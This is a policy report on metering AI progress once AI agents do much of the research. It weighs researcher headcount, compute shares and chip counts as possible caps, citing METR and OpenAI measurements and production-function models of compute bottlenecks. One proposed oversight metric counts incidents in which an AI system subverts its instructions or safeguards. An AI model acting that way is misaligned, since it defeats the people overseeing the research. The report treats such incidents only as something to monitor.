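# Which inputs could meter AI progress once human researchers are no longer the bottleneck

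## What it means to meter AI progress

AI research uses inputs that can be counted, such as skilled people's working hours, computing power (compute), data, and electricity. Metering AI progress means counting one of these inputs and treating the count as a sign of how fast AI is becoming more capable. If progress depends on that input, a company or government can also slow progress by capping it. People who want that option call its use "pacing". In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help prepare for pacing, according to the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress).

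Until recently, the limiting input to AI progress was easy to identify because people who know how to do AI research were scarce. AI systems now do part of that work, and the more of it they do, the less useful a count of researchers is for judging how fast the field is moving.

### How AI systems are developed

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if it saw its training text in a different order. So far the idea has taken only time. To test it, the researcher writes code, assembles a small dataset, and trains two small models, one with the new order and one without, to compare them. If the gain holds up in larger trials, the team uses the new order in the training run for the company's next main model, which can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The finished model then goes through evaluations, which test what it can do and how safely it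 behaves, and the results feed the next round of ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI staff stress that a failure at any one step can hold up the whole loop.

Each step draws on a different mix of inputs:

| Step | Skilled labor | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Choosing what to try and what to drop | Almost none, if people do the thinking | Results of earlier experiments |
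| Code | Writing and debugging software, building datasets | Little, if people write it | Existing code |
| Experiments | Setting up and watching test runs | Large: many small and medium runs | Samples of training data |
| Training | Spotting failures and stepping in | Very large, in a few long runs | The full training set, including text from other models |
| Evaluation | Writing tests, interpreting results | Moderate: many runs of the finished model | Test questions kept out of training |

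Human researchers set the pace of AI progress because every other input depends on them and good ones take years to train. A company with money can order more chips, but the chips add nothing if nobody has an experiment to run on them.

A research agent, meaning an AI system that carries out research tasks, has no such delay. Once a company has one that works, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, around the clock, as Chan and colleagues point out. The labor column of the table then turns into more compute. OpenAI's research organization already logs more agent time than human time. By mid-August 2026 it used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents' total had still been the smaller of the two. Somebody who gauged activity there by counting staff would miss about three quarters of the hours worked. (Hours aren't output, of course,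 and an agent's day may be worth a good deal less than a person's.)

Strictly speaking, human labor stops limiting research only when hiring more people would no longer speed it up. Until then, the bottleneck shifts. OpenAI's staff expect the tasks that resist automation to take up more and more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and they think compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. There is a separate dispute about how much faster research can go if the number of agents grows but the number of chips for experiments does not.

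### Four tests for a meter

A quantity is measurable if somebody with full access to the company can count it in a unit that will still mean the same thing next year. It is verifiable if an outsider, such as an auditor or a rival government, can confirm the count without taking the company's word for it. Developers can evade any count somehow, so the test for evasion is whether they lose more than they gain by doing so. A meter has grip if capping the input slows progress, which it won't if developers can get the same results by other means.

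Capping one use of an input may not slow AI progress if the input can be moved to other uses. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analyzed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop, so total use hardly changed. The restriction was meant as a security measure, not to slow research overall, but a regulator who capped Astra's chips to slow research would presumably have seen the same shift.

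Researcher headcount, in effect the old meter, is losing its grip on progress but does rather well on the other tests. A company knows how many researchers it employs, and Chan and colleagues list headcount among the figures that third parties could start to estimate from public sources. A company could relabel its researchers, but keeping that up for hundreds of well-known specialists would be awkward.

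Lines of code fail as a meter for a different reason. They are easy to count, but padding the count takes no effort. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics for tracking how far automation has gone and whether people can still oversee the research. These include staff surveys, trials that compare people with AI systems, records of how researchers spend their time, and incidents in which an AI system subverts its instructions or safeguards. Three of the metrics come close to being meters in the sense used here: researcher headcount, the distribution of compute among uses, and the capital share of research spending (roughly, how much of the budget goes to machines instead of people).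 Chan and colleagues consider all three relatively straightforward for a company to collect, and would have governments set up confidential reporting for the last two. They want several metrics at once because no single one tracks automation perfectly. One could cap the compute that goes to research but not survey answers, though surveys and time records can help show whether a cap is having any effect.

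### How far automation has gone

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly software work, then gives AI models the same tasks and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. It reflects how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model takes to do them. METR keeps a running record of time horizons for public models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

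Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. IFP works with a doubling time of roughly seven months, which means the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year rather than tenfold.

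The growth rate in METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the human testers really needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

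METR's tasks also favor work that a computer can check. Its November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on those. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its researchers judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a similar failure. Researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and had the papers' human authors grade the attempts. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

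IFP cites a contrary result, in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers managed 23%. The difference may be that this problem came with a score to improve, since there is no such score for choosing which question deserves a week of work.

OpenAI has measured agents on its own researchers' assignments. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed unaided 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code to serve models. In the September data, more than half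 of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. An AI classifier graded the work and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution.

None of this shows that progress as a whole has sped up. OpenAI warned in September that research has many possible bottlenecks, so the overall pace probably won't rise as fast as the counts of code and experiments. Its staff have the impression that agents are speeding up their research, but the company's compute supply has also grown a great deal since 2025, which could account for some of the extra experiments.

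The evidence for a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how eight times as much code might affect a researcher's total output. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and the new code is as good and as concise as the old, one standard economic formula gives 8 to the power of 0.5, or 2.83 times the output. Anthropic's own caveat about quantity and quality casts doubt on the second condition, but the calculation also leaves out any help with work other than coding.

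The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, working about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

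METR's staff guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, a company working at twice its old speed would be at 1.2 times without AI's contribution. The staff are also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the same finding. It may be the most important one in the assessment for metering, because someone tracking only Anthropic's training compute would have seen no extra growth to explain a doubling in the rate of progress.

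Outsiders cannot fully check the factor of two, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When METR included models from all developers in the comparison, the estimate dropped to 1.4. IFP notes that independent benchmarking by Epoch AI, a research institute, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI did find acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

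Part of the disagreement arises because insiders and outsiders can see different models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with public models alone one could argue for a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged rate. Recent internal models help raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Insiders and outsiders can also describe the same data differently. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had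 already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Human labor still partly limits AI progress. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life". At OpenAI, people still choose the research directions and decide which results to follow up, but the amount of coding, testing and monitoring that gets done now depends less on how many of those people there are.

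### A hypothetical developer

Meters are easier to compare when applied to the same company, so this example uses a hypothetical developer that owns 1,000,000 H100-equivalents (chips of any make with the combined performance of a million Nvidia H100s). It uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, meaning all work that makes its models more capable, including data generation, experiments and training. The other 34% goes to uses such as serving customers and safety research. The chip count and the 66% share are both assumptions. If the chips run constantly, they supply 24 million H100-equivalent hours a day, of which capabilities research uses 15.84 million.

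Suppose the developer halves the share of its chips used for capabilities research to 33% and rents the freed chips to customers. Capabilities research then has half as much compute, but an inspector who counts chips still finds a million. If the developer instead keeps the number of chips and the research share the same but gives half of its researchers' work to agents, headcount can fall by half while research speeds up.

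The 66% would be the hardest number for an outsider to confirm. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

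## How research speed depends on computing power once AI does the work

A developer that has automated its research uses compute to run both its AI agents and the experiments they design. Few people doubt that taking compute away would slow such a developer down. People disagree about what happens if its compute stays the same while its agents keep getting better. A cap on compute will gradually stop working if research can speed up without limit, but it could keep working for a long time if a shortage of experiments holds research back.

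### The production function

Most of the debate runs through one formula, which economists use when two inputs can partly replace each other:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labor and K is experiment compute. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 3 means progress at three times today's pace. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters relative to experiments. The exponent ρ sets how easily labor and compute can replace each other. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so adding only one of them helps a limited amount, just as a bakery with one oven can bake only so much more bread by hiring more bakers. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of experiment compute.

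If K is 1, α is 0.5 and ρ is negative, Y approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ) as L grows without limit, because L^ρ shrinks toward zero. The ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, for ρ = −0.2 and 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, for ρ = −0.4. At σ = 1 the formula becomes L^α × K^(1−α), which has no ceiling.

| Research labor, with experiment compute held at 1 | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | σ = 2 (ρ = 0.5) |
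|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 | 266 |
| No limit | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The row for 1,000 is more realistic than it may seem. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

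The columns are nearly the same in the first row but very different in the third. A company that has sped up two- or threefold, as Anthropic may have, could be in any column, so early speed-ups are very weak evidence about whether compute will hold research back later.

The choice of α = 0.5 is also open to question. If a developer spends its money efficiently, α equals labor's share of its research spending at today's starting point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive this link in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Setting α to one third lowers the ceiling of 32 to 7.6 and the ceiling of 5.7 to 2.8. The first drop is about as large as the change from one column of the table to the next.

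### When compute pays for the labor

So far a cap on compute has reduced only K. Now suppose that AI does all of the research. The developer has total research compute C and spends a share s of it on agents, and each unit of compute spent that way yields a units of labor. Then L = asC and K = (1−s)C. Putting both into the formula lets C come out in front:

Y = C × (α(as)^ρ + (1−α)(1−s)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Nothing inside the brackets depends on C. Halving C therefore halves Y, whatever σ is.

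Before automation, cutting compute slows research less because the human researchers are still there. With L held at 1 and K cut to 0.5, the pace falls to between 0.69 and 0.73 of its old level for the four elasticities in the table. Halving compute therefore slows research by roughly 30% before automation and 50% after it. The same difference would apply if the developer with a million H100-equivalents cut the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 33% (leaving aside the compute for final training runs). Automation thus makes the pace depend less on headcount and more on compute, at least at first.

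It may not stay there, because a rises. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, partly through better hardware. Suppose the developer's total compute stays fixed and is always split evenly between agents and experiments. The table then applies with a in place of L. If σ is 0.71, agents that become a hundred times as efficient raise the pace to 3.9, and further gains can't raise it past 5.7. If σ is 1, the same hundredfold gain raises the pace tenfold, and a regulator who wanted to hold the pace steady would have to cut the cap to a tenth of its original level. If σ is 2, the regulator would have to cut it to about a thirtieth.

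A developer can also change how it splits compute between agents and experiments. The best split satisfies s/(1−s) = (α/(1−α))^σ × a^(σ−1). If σ is below 1, the developer should respond to more efficient agents by moving compute from agents to experiments. This can at most double the ceiling, from 5.7 to 11.3 in the example, because K can only grow from half of C to all of it. If σ is above 1, the developer should instead move compute from experiments to agents.

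The split is therefore evidence about σ, but it is still hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share would have risen sharply under any σ, because it must have started out tiny and agents were taking over work from people during those months. So the growth doesn't show that the two uses of compute are substitutes, although taken alone it would suggest that. The direction of change will be more informative once agents do nearly all the work.

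Real companies will probably spend some time with their research only partly automated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that let agents do more research per unit of compute from improvements that let them do tasks only people could do before. In its model, people always keep some tasks, and these continue to matter because tasks are complements. Halving compute at such a company would slow research by less than half, since part of the labor would not depend on chips. The model covers only the compute that runs the agents. The paper leaves experiment compute to later work but acknowledges that it could become a bottleneck.

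### Working in parallel

Ten agents working in parallel rarely achieve as much as one agent thinking ten times as fast, because they repeat each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Modelers often represent this by raising total research effort to a power λ of at most 1. Halving compute then multiplies the pace of research by 0.5^λ, which is 0.71 if λ is 0.5. When λ is below 1, research slows by a smaller proportion than compute falls, because the developer was getting less than full value from the compute it lost.

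For example, the penalty might be a fivefold cut that falls on the agents alone. With σ = 1 and α = 0.5, the pace varies with the square root of each input.

- **Before automation**, the cut reduces only experiment compute. Progress becomes √5, or about 2.2, times slower. (A slightly lower exponent on compute, 0.43, gives 2.0.)
- **After automation**, the number of agents also falls fivefold. If effective labor varies with the square root of that number, the loss of agents slows progress by a further 5^0.25, or 1.5 times. The two effects together make it about 3.3 times slower.

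Without any parallel penalty, the second figure would be 5. With the penalty, a reasonable guess is about 3.5, since less compute might also make each agent somewhat slower or worse. The exponents are also guesses. The ordering is more reliable than the numbers, because the cut slows research more after automation than before in any version where agents run on the capped compute.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a fixed penalty understates the problem. With a fixed λ, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell finds implausible. For example, no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements. The number of researchers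 who can usefully work at once depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, such as software for coordinating teams of agents, and that technology also has to improve.

Trammell identifies two limits for AI research. The first is serial depth. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs in parallel but can shorten each run only so far. The second is coordination, since a million agents need a million useful tasks. Agents should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share their logs instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, after which coordination could become a limit again.

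How much this matters depends on growth rates that nobody has measured. If coordination improves as quickly as the supply of agents grows, the usual models hold. If it improves more slowly, acceleration comes later, and if it improves more slowly still, automation speeds up research but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

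There is already some evidence that agents run out of useful things to do. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. It tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Agents found some cheap improvements early, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their performance leveled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. The human contestants' total effort was worth an estimated $250,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the plateau may well have moved since.

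Limits on how much research can run in parallel make a count of chips overstate what a developer can do. They also mean that the first chips a cap removes are the least useful ones. Ten slow chips and one chip that is ten times as fast count equally in H100-equivalents, but only the fast chip shortens an experiment whose steps must run in order.

### Can labor replace experiments?

Lacking a good measurement of σ for AI research, Epoch AI cited an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, or ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI applied this estimate to a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. It argued that complementarity this strong would make the acceleration die out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

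*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, is the most thorough reply. Davidson accepts that experiments need compute but doubts that elasticities estimated from factories are a good guide to AI research. Those estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Longer-run estimates also tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses have time to reorganize around whichever input has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI agents might reorganize a research program in days.

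Factory data also describe more workers, never smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median. Their median answer was six times. That is already above the 5.7 ceiling, before anyone adds a single extra researcher. (It is of course a guess by eight people.)

Davidson puts most weight on two other points. First, the ceilings seem too low. Unlimited expert labor could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones, and tune every layer of the software. Davidson therefore finds it implausible that the maximum is below ten times today's pace, and doubts that it is below 30 times. Second, AI could improve by several routes, and a shortage of compute stops progress only if it blocks all of them. For example, improving the software around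 an existing model may require few large experiments.

On this basis Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. The first few arguments give good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure but don't provide a better one. The range depends mainly on a judgment about the maximum speed, and Davidson concedes that a skeptic could accept a low maximum.

Davidson also estimated a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software alone multiplies effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Even within Davidson's range, a compute cap would slow a fully automated developer immediately, because each halving of compute halves its pace. But the cap can't prevent that pace from first rising thirtyfold or more.

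Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly at AI companies. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they compared compute per employee with the price of labor relative to compute. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs should increase its compute per employee by σ percent.

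The first version of the analysis treats raw research compute as the input and gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute easy to replace with labor. The second version instead uses the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs, and gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

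The two versions diverge because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies shifted their spending toward it, as they would if compute and labor were substitutes. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The wage share of spending still fell, as it would if experiments and labor were complements.

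Whitfill and Wu find arguments for each version. The first uses better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. The data are weak in either case. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

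A constant error in that ratio would leave the estimates of σ unchanged. The ratio's constancy is a bigger problem, because the number of near-frontier experiments then never changes in the data. The second regression therefore explains only changes in headcount, which is weak evidence for a claim about experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

The first estimate of σ is also fragile. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to their main one, but 0.89 is below 1 and so implies a ceiling on research speed. With α = 0.5, that ceiling would be about 325 times today's pace, which is hardly a constraint, so how far σ lies below 1 matters much more than whether it does.

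In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on substitution between labor and compute inconclusive. They would like companies to give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare the results, perhaps using agents as the labor to save money. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

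### If experiments get cheaper too

Better algorithms make agents more efficient, and they can also reduce the compute that an experiment needs. If b is the number of experiments that a unit of compute supports, then K = b(1−s)C. When a and b both double, Y doubles, whatever σ is. The ceiling on Y disappears because K is no longer fixed.

An earlier Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, points out that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both might keep getting faster. Davidson considers this one of the better arguments against a bottleneck.

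The usual answer is that only near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs, count. Whitfill and Wu observe that a better algorithm makes compute go further by the same proportion in experiments and in training. A company that uses its savings to train a more capable model therefore can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. Davidson also points out that training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

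The second reply is strong against the claim that near-frontier experiments are strictly necessary, but weaker against the milder claim that the most valuable discoveries need large experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports research that supports the milder claim, finding that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence from another team, which put progress in the main phase of training at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

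If that pattern holds, a cap would slow progress in two ways, because developers would find fewer of the best improvements and would lack the training compute to benefit from those they did find. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until training compute catches up. They also give a reason to doubt the pattern, which is that companies may have found methods that favor large scale because they expected to keep scaling. A developer with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work on small runs, as university groups do now. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider the value of small experiments an open question and call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

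The difference matters to a regulator because gains in algorithmic efficiency can weaken a fixed cap on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of these gains ranging from 1.5-fold a year, the figure for small models, to 10-fold. At 3-fold a year, a cap fixed in FLOP would allow three times as many experiments at a given level of capability each year as the year before. Most of that increase would be worth little if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, but if small experiments are good enough, the regulator would have to lower the cap every year to keep it equally strict.

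### Acceleration without more chips

After full automation, better software increases the effective supply of researchers, but new ideas also become harder to find. The returns to research effort, written r, summarize the balance between these effects. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually fades if r is below 1, even with no compute bottleneck.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that with such values, the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months and each later doubling about 76% as long as the one before. After roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

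That calculation ignores compute, which can limit the pace of research in the production function. With ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, research on fixed experiment compute can't exceed 5.7 times its starting pace, so a tenfold speed-up is impossible. With ρ = −0.2, a tenfold speed-up is possible at α = 0.5, but if α is nearer one third, the limit is 7.6 times. The estimates of r are also shaky. Two of their three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the historical data come from years when compute grew rapidly, which probably makes software research look more productive than it would be if compute were capped.

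Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration with no growth in outside inputs. They calculate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point, by spreading a fourfold productivity gain, self-reported by Anthropic's staff, over a rise of 16 points since February 2025. Fourfold is very likely too high, so the average gain per point over that period was probably below 9%. But an average hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. If the gain is below the threshold, a developer with fixed compute would progress more slowly over time, and a compute cap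 works best in that case.

### Less compute or slower growth

Cutting the amount of compute is different from cutting its growth rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the case in which experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only acceleration. In the model, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's growth rate.

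As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which share algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, with some leveling off at the high end. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years.

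Evidence from the past year weakens the assumption that only compute matters. METR's latest doubling time for the horizon is 3.6 months, about half the seven months on which Whitfill and colleagues built their model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity still doubles only about every seven months. Research compute at the leading companies may have grown faster than the world total, which could explain some of the faster progress, but AI labor is an obvious candidate for explaining the rest.

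The model is still useful for comparing two kinds of cap. If a regulator halves a developer's compute once and then lets it grow at the old rate, the developer regains its original compute after one doubling time, which is seven months at the world's current growth rate. All its later progress is delayed by about that long. If the regulator instead halves compute's growth rate, capabilities grow at half their former rate for as long as the limit holds, and the delay keeps getting longer.

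## Chips: counting the hardware

Most proposals to cap compute start by counting chips, for reasons that predate automated research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Anyone can copy a dataset or a model without taking it from its owner. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep others from using it, and time one user spends on it is unavailable to anyone else. Large clusters also use a noticeable amount of power, and only a few companies can make the chips.

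Their list of possible uses included changing the overall pace of AI progress. They also described computing power as easy to measure, report and verify. Measuring it has since gone fairly well, but verification has gone much worse.

### From factory to data center

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips. Each one also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory. A packaging company joins the processor to its memory, and the chip's designer, such as Nvidia, sells the result to a server maker or a cloud company. The servers then go to a data center, whose owner very often rents them out.

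| Stage | Who has the count | Main gap in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The foundry, by customer and design | Unknown final buyer |
| Memory | Makers of high-bandwidth memory | Amount per chip varies |
| Packaging | The company that joins chip and memory | Unknown final buyer |
| Sale | Chip designers and server makers | Later resale |
| Shipping | Customs agencies at both ends | False or vague declarations |
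| Installation | Data center operators | Chips in storage or moved elsewhere |
| Use | Cloud companies and their customers | Customers who act for somebody else |

The early counts are the cleanest because few companies hold them. They can also be checked against each other. If memory makers shipped enough stacks for ten million chips but chip designers declared only eight million, someone would have to explain the difference. But a foundry doesn't know where its chips will end up, and a regulator who wants to pace AI research cares mostly about the last row.

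Chip designers rarely disclose unit sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database infers them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. The database counts chips on delivery, which can be some time before anyone switches them on, and it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

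### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100 equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. (An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, which is precise enough for much AI work.) Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as the H100, so each TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

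Suppose the hypothetical developer with a million H100-equivalents has 400,000 actual H100s and makes up the rest with TPUv7s. Each TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, so the developer needs 600,000 ÷ 2.3, or about 261,000 of them. An inspector would count about 661,000 chips in total.

US export rules use a related unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length makes the choice of number format matter less, because most chips do half as many operations per second when the numbers are twice as long. Epoch AI considers the choice unimportant in most cases for the same reason.

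Nvidia's B200 is one exception. It does somewhat more than twice as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, and its speed doubles again with 4-bit numbers, for which the H100 has no special circuits. A developer that moves its work to 4 bits would get roughly twice as much out of each B200, compared with an H100, as the 8-bit conversion suggests.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, makes a bigger difference. A language model writes its output one small piece (a token) at a time, and for every piece the chip has to read much of the model from memory. The arithmetic circuits often sit waiting. For this reason, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* measures the capacity to run research agents in memory bandwidth. On the manufacturers' published specifications, the two units compare like this:

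| Chip | H100-equivalents by 8-bit operations | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| H100 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 1 | 1.4 |
| TPUv7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The H20 is the extreme case because Nvidia designed it to comply with US limits on sales to China, which restricted operations much more tightly than memory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US restricted them, and counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by memory bandwidth, they come to about 1.8 million, eight times as many. Both counts are valid, but the second may be more useful for a developer whose research labor consists of agents.

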